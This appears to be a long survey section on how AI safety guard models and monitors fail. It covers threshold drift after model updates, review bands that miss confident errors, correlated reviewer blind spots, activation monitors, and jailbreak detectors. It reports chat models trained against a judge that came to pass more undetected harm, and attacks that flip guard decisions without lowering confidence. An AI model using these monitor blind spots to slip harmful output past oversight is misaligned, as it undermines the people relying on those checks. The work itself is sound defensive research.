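A threshold can also stop working when the model changes, even if the inputs stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained each probe on the activations of one version of a language model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold.

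In 10 of 18 cases, the false-alarm rate at least doubled. The worst case was the update from the base version of Mistral 7B to its chat version, which raised the rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another case, between two releases of the chat version, the false-alarm rate fell by more than half, and the share of harmful prompts caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%.

The AUROC, which measures ranking quality, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases, so a routine check of ranking would not have revealed a problem. An update can shift all the scores or spread them out, moving many harmless prompts across a fixed threshold without changing the order much. Changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores explained most of the changes in false alarms.

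Moving the threshold is the right repair here, unlike with confident misses. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and used the results to choose a new threshold. In the nine cases where they report this repair, it returned the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target. The method needs no new labelled examples, but the stored prompts have to be secure. When high-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of them, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

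The repair doesn't always fully restore the old detection rate. In the worst case above, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the repair.

It's uncertain how often this happens to guard models. A probe depends on another model's activations, which change whenever that model does. A guard model has its own weights, so it is affected only when someone updates the guard. Also, eight of the 10 cases with doubled false alarms came from the first half of the study, where all the original models were base models and the updated chat models read prompts without their usual formatting. Operators could still run the same check when they replace one version of a guard with another, because a score of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in both.

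## Why reviewing uncertain cases leaves confident misses untouched

Many moderation systems act on a guard's confident labels and send the uncertain ones to a person or a stronger model. This catches a good share of the guard's errors, but a confident miss never reaches the reviewer, because the system uses the guard's own mistaken confidence to decide what to review. Requiring more confidence to skip review reduces these misses but sends many more cases to reviewers. When Lee and colleagues raised Jev's threshold from 0.93 to 0.99, its confident misses fell from 11.2% to 1.9% of harmful replies, but 63% of all replies then needed review. Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the guard. In another test, two frontier models each caught only one of ten harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed.

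### How a review band works

The review band is the range of low-confidence scores that a system sends to a reviewer. The system compares the guard's confidence with a confidence bar. At or above the bar, the guard's label stands. Below it, the reviewer's verdict replaces the guard's. With a bar of 0.93, the band covers unsafe probabilities between 0.07 and 0.93:

| p | Guard's label | Confidence | Outcome |
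|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | unsafe | 0.98 | system blocks the item |
| 0.60 | unsafe | 0.60 | reviewer decides |
| 0.20 | safe | 0.80 | reviewer decides |
| 0.02 | safe | 0.98 | system passes the item |

If the last item is harmful, it is a confident miss, and the system passes it as it would a harmless item with the same score.

Let u be the share of harmful items that the guard confidently labels safe, b the share that falls in the band, and r the fraction of those that the reviewer catches. The share of harm that gets through is then

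$$\text{missed} = u + b\,(1 - r)$$

A better reviewer raises r, but even a perfect one leaves u. For Jev at a bar of 0.93, u was 11.2%.

How likely an error must be to justify review depends on the costs of reviews and errors. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) set the cost of a human review at about 0.64 times the cost of an undetected error, which they estimate from lost customers. An operator worried about dangerous content would probably assign errors a much higher cost. If an undetected error costs as much as 100 reviews and reviewers are always right, review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 1%. But if the system estimates that chance from the guard's confidence, a harmful item with p = 0.002 appears to have an error chance of only 0.2%, so even this cautious operator wouldn't review it.

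### What review catches

*Safety-Flag* gives the basic case for review. For each of its six general-purpose models, it ranks the items by confidence, sets aside the least confident ones and measures the error rate on the rest. The last column below, calculated from the others, gives the share of the model's errors that remain in the confident half. This share would be 50% if confidence were unrelated to errors. All figures are percentages.

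| Model | Error, no review | Error on rest, 20% reviewed | Error on rest, 50% reviewed | Errors left in confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3 | 12.6 | 8.4 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5 | 13.7 | 8.4 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5 | 20.9 | 12.0 | 24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2 | 29.0 | 24.7 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4 | 43.3 | 33.2 | 36 |

Review helps every model, but reviewing half of all items is a heavy load for people. Temperature scaling wouldn't improve these results because it doesn't change the order of the items.

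The errors include false alarms as well as missed harms. Most of OLMo-2-7B's errors are missed harms, and its results are among the weakest. Even if all its false alarms were in the confident half, more than a quarter of its missed harms would have to be there too.

OLMo's confident errors also seem to cluster in certain kinds of content. When the least confident half is taken from each dataset separately, rather than from all the data together, the remaining error is 19.3% instead of 24.7%. A single confidence threshold therefore sends too few items to review from the datasets where OLMo does worst. One of these may be BeaverTails, where OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items.

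For the four dedicated guards, *Safety-Flag* gives only the average error rate over all possible amounts of review. If confidence were uninformative, that average would equal the ordinary error rate. It is about half the ordinary rate for Llama Guard 3 (9.4% against roughly 20%) and Aegis (8.3% against 18%), and the reduction is smaller for ShieldGemma (17.4% against about 27%). Review would therefore help all four guards, but these averages don't separate missed harms from false alarms either.

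*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with Jev as the first judge and OpenAI's GPT-6 as the reviewer, though the main task was choosing the better of two answers, not detecting harm. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, fixed in advance, 31.5% of 1,610 pairs went to GPT-6, and these contained 85% of Jev's errors. The combined system was right on 93.4% of the pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost about 41% as much.

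This worked less well when the worse answer was the more elaborately written one. On those pairs, 7.9% of Jev's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% on pairs where the better answer was the more elaborate one. Elaborate writing has a similar effect on review to a jailbreak, since Jev made more errors without a matching loss of confidence. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) likewise found that when attacks reversed the decisions of guardrail models, the reversed decisions were no less confident than the originals.

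### The price of a wider band

An operator can send a larger number of confident misses to review by raising the confidence threshold. In the offline test by Lee and colleagues, raising it from 0.93 to 0.99 added about 700 reviews, which included 25 more harmful replies, or one for every 28 reviews. One in six replies in that test was harmful. The share would be much smaller in ordinary traffic, so finding each harmful reply would take many more reviews.

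Li and colleagues found a similar tradeoff. To match GPT-6's accuracy on the pairs with a misleading style, they needed a confidence threshold of 0.99, which sent 76% of those pairs to GPT-6.

A lower blocking threshold blocks the extra harmless items automatically, whereas a wider band sends them to a reviewer, who can clear some or all of them depending on the reviewer's accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested this on 40 replies in Jev's band, nine of which had a final human label of harmful. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini caught seven of the nine but also flagged 58% of the harmless replies. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight and flagged 26% of the harmless replies. A wider band would contain more ordinary text, which is probably easier to clear, so its false-alarm rates may be lower.

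### Reviewers with the same blind spots

If an operator reviewed every case, confident misses would reach a reviewer, but the reviewer would still have to recognise the harm.

To test this, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge replies that Jev had classified confidently. On replies to harmful prompts, GPT-4o mini agreed with Jev 97.4% to 98.1% of the time. This agreement alone is weak evidence about blind spots, since most of these replies were probably refusals that any competent reviewer would pass.

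The ten harmful replies from the human audit, all of which Jev had confidently passed, are a more direct test. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, the same reply. With so few cases, the stronger models' true catch rate could be as high as about 45%.

The models may also have been right about some of the ten replies, since only one of the two annotators had chosen "harmful" for each. A second human reviewer might well have passed them too. Results were better in a larger comparison, where GPT-4o mini caught between 23% and 65% of the confident misses identified by another model, depending on the training run. But such model labels greatly overstated the number of confident misses in the audit, so a "catch" in this comparison may often be two models flagging the same harmless reply.

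Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same pattern on a larger scale, though in grading essays, dialogue and other text rather than in safety. They compared Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven test sets with the verdicts of three language models on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have done so, based on how often each model gives that answer on similar items. More expensive models from the same three companies did little better, repeating 94.8% of the errors.

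A second judge, Perplexity's Decider, had a similar problem. The language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, against an expected 48%. The human labels may again explain this. Several people had rated 72 of the 84 items in Jev's sample, and they disagreed on 62 of those.

A stronger reviewer may add little to a judge's most confident verdicts. In the study by Li and colleagues, Jev judged 2,332 items with a confidence of 1 and was right on 97.8% of them, which leaves about 50 errors. GPT-6 and Jev were both right or both wrong on all but two of these items, so having GPT-6 review all 2,332 could have corrected at most two errors. Some of the 50 may not be real errors, though. A person checked 26 factual answers that both judges had supposedly got wrong and found that the evidence didn't support the official label for 24 of them.

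The two models differed much more on difficult items. On JudgeBench, which tests reasoning, mathematics, coding and knowledge, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors. Jev had low confidence in most of its errors there, so reviewing uncertain cases worked as intended. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident. A reviewer that corrects many uncertain errors can therefore still correct few confident ones.

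A more accurate reviewer's errors aren't necessarily more independent of the classifier's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, as do models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

A panel of reviewers has the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. They estimate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which matches the usual formula for n equally correlated judges:

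$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, or about 4.8, so a hundred judges with that level of correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

### Errors that never appear in the records

Reviewers' corrections also provide data on the classifier's errors. But they come only from cases the classifier was uncertain about, so an operator who estimates the miss rate from them will leave out every confident miss.

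Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how misleading such internal figures can be. In their system, a cheap model answers maths questions and a second model, the verifier, either accepts each answer or sends the question to a stronger model. As the researchers repeatedly retrained the cheap model on the corrections, the error rate estimated from the verifier's judgements stayed near 3%, while the true rate, measured against correct answers the verifier didn't see, ranged from 14% to 32%.

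On a harder set of questions, a stronger verifier accepted about 5% of the wrong answers instead of 42%. However, it sent 46% of the questions to the stronger model, although only 39% of the weaker model's answers were wrong. Verifiers also missed a larger share of wrong answers as the answering model improved. One accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion, probably because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing. These tests used maths answers rather than harmful replies, but an output guard could likewise miss a larger share of harmful replies as the chat model it checks becomes more capable.

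### Training a chat model against the judge

When a chat model is trained by reinforcement learning on the judge's scores, it becomes more likely to write the kinds of reply that the judge rates as safe. A harmful reply that the judge gives a low probability of harm, such as p = 0.03, earns almost the full reward, so training could push the model towards harm that the judge fails to detect.

Lee and colleagues tested two kinds of reward for replies to harmful prompts. The probability reward was 1 − p. The yes/no reward was 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They used Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" label to identify harmful replies during training, and tracked two measures:

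- The gate-pass rate is the share of harmful replies that Jev confidently passes.
- The passed-harm rate is the number of those confident misses divided by all replies to harmful prompts.

The passed-harm rate therefore equals the gate-pass rate multiplied by the share of replies that are harmful. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as the main runs with Llama-3.1-8B show. Each cell gives the percentages for the first 50 training steps and the last 150.

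| Reward | Harmful replies | Gate-pass rate | Passed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3 → 3.0 | 14.3 → 18.1 | 1.48 → 0.54 |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9 → 4.0 | 12.5 → 32.1 | 1.74 → 1.30 |
| Yes/no, run 1 | 17.1 → 16.5 | 14.1 → 23.9 | 2.41 → 3.93 |
| Yes/no, run 2 | 19.5 → 12.4 | 10.3 → 30.2 | 2.00 → 3.74 |

Under the probability reward, confident misses became less common but made up a larger share of the remaining harm, because the harm Jev could detect fell faster during training than the harm it missed. The passed-harm rate fell in all 11 runs with this reward, which covered two chat models, but the drop was statistically significant in only seven.

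Under the yes/no reward, the passed-harm rate rose significantly in both runs, even though the model produced fewer harmful replies overall. The success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 28.7% before training to about 16.5%, so an operator relying on that benchmark would have seen only an improvement.

The reason for the difference is uncertain. This kind of training compares eight replies to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from that prompt if all eight get the same reward. That happened for 92% of harmful prompts under the yes/no reward and for 70% to 75% under the probability reward, so the yes/no reward gave the model much less to learn from.

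The evidence that more harm passed is also limited. It comes from two runs on one chat model, without a human check. The increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, and the change on those prompts was not significant when measured with a second reference model, gpt-oss-120b.

Adding a review band during training didn't clearly help. In two further Llama runs with the probability reward, GPT-4o mini scored the replies on which Jev's confidence was below 0.93. The passed-harm rate rose from 1.58% to 2.59% in one run and from 1.65% to 2.27% in the other, though neither rise was significant. The trained models also refused more harmless questions that looked risky (50% and 39%, up from 26% and 16% without the reviewer). With Qwen2.5-7B as the chat model, the passed-harm rate fell slightly in both runs.

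The choice of judge may matter as well as the form of the reward. When WildGuard's probability replaced Jev's, passed harm barely changed as measured by Qwen3Guard, but as measured by gpt-oss-120b it rose in both runs, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the replies behind this rise began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content, which fits the refusal cue that Feng and colleagues found in WildGuard. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of these 310 replies unsafe.

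## Which designs keep the score informative

A design keeps a guard's score informative if the guard misses fewer attacks or harms absent from its training at the same false-alarm rate, or at least misses them with less confidence. No design tested so far does this in all cases. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) cut calibration error on unfamiliar formats to 10% or less, but its calibration method barely changed the guard's F1. *Reflect-Guard* (Lin, You and colleagues, 2026) raised the share of disguised harms caught from 51% to 92%, but false alarms on disguised harmless prompts rose from about 7% to 28%. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared monitors of a model's internal activations with the model's own refusals at equal false-alarm rates. The only monitors that clearly caught more harm were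 those that followed the model's decision to refuse. None of the three papers tested attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Penalising overconfidence in training

LLaDA-Guard and ResponseGuard change how a guard computes its score. UniGuard, released in October 2026, changes what training rewards. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and presented each in up to five formats: a prompt, a reply, a conversation, and logs of one or several AI agents at work. They trained the smallest Qwen3Guard model (0.6 billion parameters) on all of these. One part of the training loss compares the guard's confidence on one version of a case with its performance on the others:

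$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Big[\lambda_{over}\max(0,\;c_i - r_i - 0.05)^2 + \lambda_{under}\max(0,\;r_i - c_i - 0.05)^2\Big]$$

Here $c_i$ is the guard's confidence on version i, and $r_i$ is the average probability it gives the correct label on the other versions in the same training batch. Gaps of up to 0.05 carry no penalty. Pham and colleagues set $\lambda_{over}$ to 0.2 and $\lambda_{under}$ to 0.1, so the penalty for overconfidence is twice the penalty for equal underconfidence.

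This term doesn't directly penalise a confident miss. Suppose the two versions of a case in a batch are a harmful prompt, which the guard correctly labels "unsafe" with confidence 0.95, and the matching agent log, which it wrongly labels "safe" with confidence 0.97. For the log, c is 0.97 and r is 0.95, so the penalty is zero. For the prompt, c is 0.95 and r is 0.03, so the penalty is 0.2 × 0.87², or about 0.15. The term therefore lowers the guard's confidence on the prompt, which it labelled correctly, and the ordinary classification loss has to correct the label on the log.

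Pham and colleagues tested the guard on agent logs in a new format (ATBench) and on two sets where each example comes with its own policy (PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench). To simulate review, they used development data to choose the confidence threshold that gave the best F1 while accepting at least 80% of the guard's labels, then applied it to the new sets. Each cell gives the percentage without the calibration loss, then with it.

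| Test set | ECE | Labels accepted | F1 on accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 26.4 → 7.9 | 34.1 → 73.3 | 87.5 → 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 38.1 → 10.0 | 41.9 → 78.4 | 79.9 → 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 25.4 → 5.9 | 40.7 → 75.9 | 85.4 → 82.3 |

With the loss, the threshold accepted nearly the intended share of labels on unfamiliar formats, which makes the reviewers' workload easier to predict. Temperature scaling was less effective, leaving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12% to 22%.

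The guard with the calibration loss also lets more errors skip review. If correctly flagged harms make up the same share of accepted labels in both versions, it lets through about two to five times as many wrong labels, partly because it accepts about twice as many labels in total. A fair test would count the errors when both versions accept the same share of labels, but in the published comparison both the share and the number of errors vary.

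The calibration loss changed F1 on all labels by at most about 2 points. Most of the improvement came from training on several formats, which raised F1 on ATBench from 9.8% to 66.0% without the calibration loss. Pham and colleagues don't report miss rates at a fixed false-alarm rate or claim that the method carries over to new kinds of harm.

### Reasoning about intent before the verdict

Reflect-Guard, from May 2026, is a version of Llama Guard 3 that writes a short analysis of the prompt before its verdict. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write such analyses for 1,000 labelled prompts, pointing out devices such as role-play or a fictional setting. They then trained the guard to reproduce the analyses, and trained another version on the same prompts with only the labels.

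The table shows results, in percent, on the 796 adversarial prompts in WildGuardMix's test set. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the paper's recall and precision.

| Version | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama Guard 3 | 51.3 | 7 |
| Trained on labels only | 84.5 | 17 |
| Trained on analyses and labels | 92.1 | 28 |

Most of the gain came from the extra training rather than the written analysis. With the analysis added, the guard caught another 7.6% of the disguised harms but flagged about 11% more of the disguised harmless prompts. On plain prompts, it caught fewer harms than the guard trained on labels alone (81.6% against 86.0%). Asking the original guard to write an analysis without new training didn't help.

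Lin and colleagues argue that the analysis does more than lower the threshold, because it made the guard stricter on disguised prompts and more lenient on plain ones. That is probably right, but each version has only one operating point, so the results don't show whether Reflect-Guard would still catch more harm if its false-alarm rate were held at 7%.

Half of the training prompts come from the same collection as the test prompts, so some of the disguises may have been familiar from training. A separate test used 282 prompts from three attack methods in JailbreakBench. Reflect-Guard caught 98.2% of them, the original guard caught 89.7%, and the version trained only on labels caught all of them. All 282 prompts were harmful, so this test can't measure false alarms.

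Reflect-Guard still missed 103 harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix test, typically describing them in its analyses as educational or benign. Lin and colleagues report no probabilities, but verdicts that follow such analyses may well be confident, as nearly all of GuardReasoner-VL's were. Of the 103 prompts, 78 were also missed by both the original guard and the label-only version. Most of these 78 involved private information or social stereotypes, which the training data barely covered, so learning to recognise disguises did little to help the guard detect unfamiliar harms.

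### Monitors that read a model's activations

A chat model's internal activations might show that a request is harmful even when the model agrees to answer it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained small classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and found useful safety signals on three benchmarks.

In October 2026, Mishra and colleagues published a stricter test that compared 38 monitors on 15 chat models. It used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests that other researchers or a language model had reworded. The changes included misspellings, persuasive arguments, jailbreak wrappers and, for some harmless requests, violent-sounding words. For each chat model, they set every monitor's threshold to flag the same share of harmless requests that the model refused, typically about 4.5%. The table gives the median share of harmful requests caught.

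| Detector | Harmful requests caught (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32 |
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 23 |
| Linear probe, read at the end of the request | 32 |
| Sentence-embedding classifier, same training data as the probe | 33 |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40 |

Latent Guard, an earlier activation monitor, checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless examples. With activations from the end of the request, its score was mostly independent of the model's decision to refuse, but it caught less harm than the refusals did. With activations from just before the reply, it caught more because its score reflected that decision.

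Mishra and colleagues tested prompts on which two models made opposite decisions about whether to refuse. A score that measures only the request's harmfulness can't match both decisions, but the score taken just before the reply tended to match each model's own choice. Part of that score's advantage, however, came from counting refusals too narrowly. In a check of 135 harmful requests counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were hedged or partial, or were refusals in unusual words.

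A monitor that copies the model's refusal decision will tend to miss harmful requests disguised so well that the model doesn't refuse them. Monitors that read the end of the request did catch more than refusals when the requests were reworded as persuasive arguments. Refusals caught only 4.7% of those harmful requests, while the best monitor caught about 26%. With other kinds of rewording, these monitors often caught fewer harmful requests than refusals did.

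Mishra and colleagues' results also suggest why earlier tests looked better. On held-out prompts that resembled the training data, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the reworded requests, Latent Guard's AUROC fell to 0.62 when it read activations at the end of the request.

Mishra and colleagues set each threshold using only about 24 harmless prompts per model. They tested simple monitors that read one position and left out attacks designed to change the activations. Their test still shows that separate classifiers can outperform the refusals. Llama Guard 3 caught more than the refusals did in nine of the 15 models and less in two. The commercial judge Jev outperformed both the activation monitors and the refusals on the same requests.

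### Predicting an unsafe reply from its opening

ProbGuard, published in August 2026, estimates the chance that a chat model's finished reply will be unsafe. It uses both the prompt and the chat model's probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first ten steps of the reply.

Huang and colleagues sampled 16 continuations from each opening, had a judge model label them, and used the fraction labeled unsafe as the guard's training target. If four were labeled unsafe, the target was 0.25. Ordinary guard training would label the opening either 0 or 1, which doesn't directly train the guard to give uncertain cases intermediate scores.

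Across three chat models and three datasets, ProbGuard's expected calibration error ranged from 0.7% to 9.9%, compared with 23% to 42% for Llama Guard 3. This comparison favours ProbGuard, because the probabilities used as ground truth come from the same sampling method and judge that produced its training targets. A harmful reply that the judge confidently labelled safe would count as safe in both training and testing.

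Huang and colleagues also ran six jailbreak attacks on 200 harmful requests, with Qwen3-8B as the chat model. The training prompts came from three public safety datasets, not from running these attacks. Of the 1,200 attempts, 550 succeeded without a defence, 29 with Llama Guard 3 and 9 with ProbGuard.

This apparent gain on unfamiliar attacks fits the finding that guards are better calibrated on replies than on attack prompts, but ProbGuard may simply have stopped more replies of every kind. Huang and colleagues set each defence's threshold for the best F1 on one of the datasets, not for equal false-alarm rates, and the attack test had no harmless prompts. The attacks also targeted the chat model rather than ProbGuard, and an attacker who knew about ProbGuard might try to put a harmless opening before the harmful content.

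### Flagging unfamiliar input separately

Another approach measures how unusual an input is and uses that alongside the unsafe probability. The simplest detectors, which *SoK* describes, flag a prompt if a language model assigns its wording a low probability. These detectors could catch a string of random characters but probably not a fluent story.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built a small guard that keeps the two judgements apart. It gives each prompt an ordinary safe or unsafe label, then measures how far the prompt's internal representation lies from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe one. It flags the prompt as unfamiliar if

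$$\min(d_{safe},\, d_{unsafe}) > \tau$$

where τ is a fixed limit. This supplies information that the two-label probability leaves out.

The guard flagged 95.5% of jailbreak prompts from attacks it hadn't seen, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were such attacks. Its training had included other jailbreak prompts as examples of unfamiliar text, so jailbreaks were not entirely new to it. The 96.8% figure also depends on how common attacks are. If half the test prompts were attacks, the guard flagged about 3% of ordinary prompts. On a service where one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, that rate would produce about 33 false flags for every attack found.

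Yang and colleagues also used the flagged prompts to retrain the guard. It typically reached its best performance against a new attack after two updates, and its F1 on familiar prompts was still about 85% at the end. Retraining could help against repeated attacks, but the first few prompts may still get through.

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) combine the two judgements again by treating unfamiliar text as harmful. Their detector, T3, learns only from about 40,000 safe prompts, so its training data contains no attacks. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts each system flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. The ranges cover two versions of T3.

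| Source of harmful prompts | T3 | Llama Guard 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16–17 | 75 |
| JailbreakBench | 45–54 | 67 |
| XSTest | 81–88 | 91 |
| HarmBench | 59–67 | 36 |

By this measure, T3 does better than the small Llama Guard on three of the four sets, but its false-alarm rate is close to usable only on AdvBench. The comparison also favors T3, because the harmless prompts come from the same three collections as its training data. T3 could therefore separate harmful from harmless prompts partly by style, the problem Fomin found in detectors of malicious prompts. T3 would also tend to flag unusual but harmless prompts from ordinary users. The test uses fixed sets of prompts, so it provides little evidence of how T3 would handle attackers who try to make a request look typical.

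Both designs may miss disguises that resemble ordinary text, such as requests presented as teaching material.

A series of prompts can reveal more than one prompt does. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, test whether a stream of attack prompts could come from any known attack method. For each known method k, they calculate $p_k$, roughly the share of its stored examples that are at least as unusual for that method as the new prompt. They then average over the latest ten prompts and keep the result for the method that fits best:

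$$C = \min_k \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} -\log p_k(x_t)$$

Their detector, Persist-3, raises an alarm when C stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, so a full decision uses 12 prompts. It detected 46% of the unseen attack sources, and a version that uses the whole history detected 65%. Adding either version to an existing jailbreak detector escalated another 7% to 10% of the attacks that had originally succeeded.

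After an alarm, the system escalates every later prompt in the stream. Because these streams contain only attacks, the test doesn't show how many harmless prompts the system would escalate in ordinary traffic. An attacker could also spread prompts over many accounts, leaving too few in each stream to raise an alarm.

### What formal verification guarantees

Testing a classifier on known attacks can't guarantee that it will catch a new one. In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues tried to prove that a classifier flags every input in a region. They analyzed only its final step, which computes a score z = w·x + b from an internal representation x and converts that score to a probability.

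They recorded the representations of 10,000 known toxic statements and drew a box around them. If the box runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$ in dimension i, the lowest score anywhere inside it is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b$$

If the lowest score in the box is above the threshold, the classifier will flag every representation in it. The proof is exact and quick to compute, and it would hold against an adaptive attacker whose prompt landed in the box.

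Kezins and colleagues tested three classifiers they had trained themselves, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using both one large box and several smaller ones. None of the boxes passed. Some of the toxic statements had scores as low as 0.002 to 0.070, and because the large box contains every statement used to draw it, one score that low is enough to make it fail. An ordinary test on the same statements would also have found these low scores.

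Kezins and colleagues then replaced the boxes with a statistical model of where toxic statements tend to lie. They estimated that, at the usual thresholds, the GPT-2 classifier would flag 90% of this distribution, the Llama classifier 80% and the BERT classifier 55%. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its estimate to 100%, but also raised false alarms from about 6 to 59 of the 100 harmless test statements.

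Even if a box passed, the proof would cover only what happens after the classifier has turned a prompt into an internal representation. It can't guarantee that a new harmful prompt will produce a representation inside the box. A jailbreak could move the representation outside, and a kind of harm missing from the original examples may never have been inside. The method also leaves the classifier's scores unchanged, so at best it shows where the classifier is reliable.
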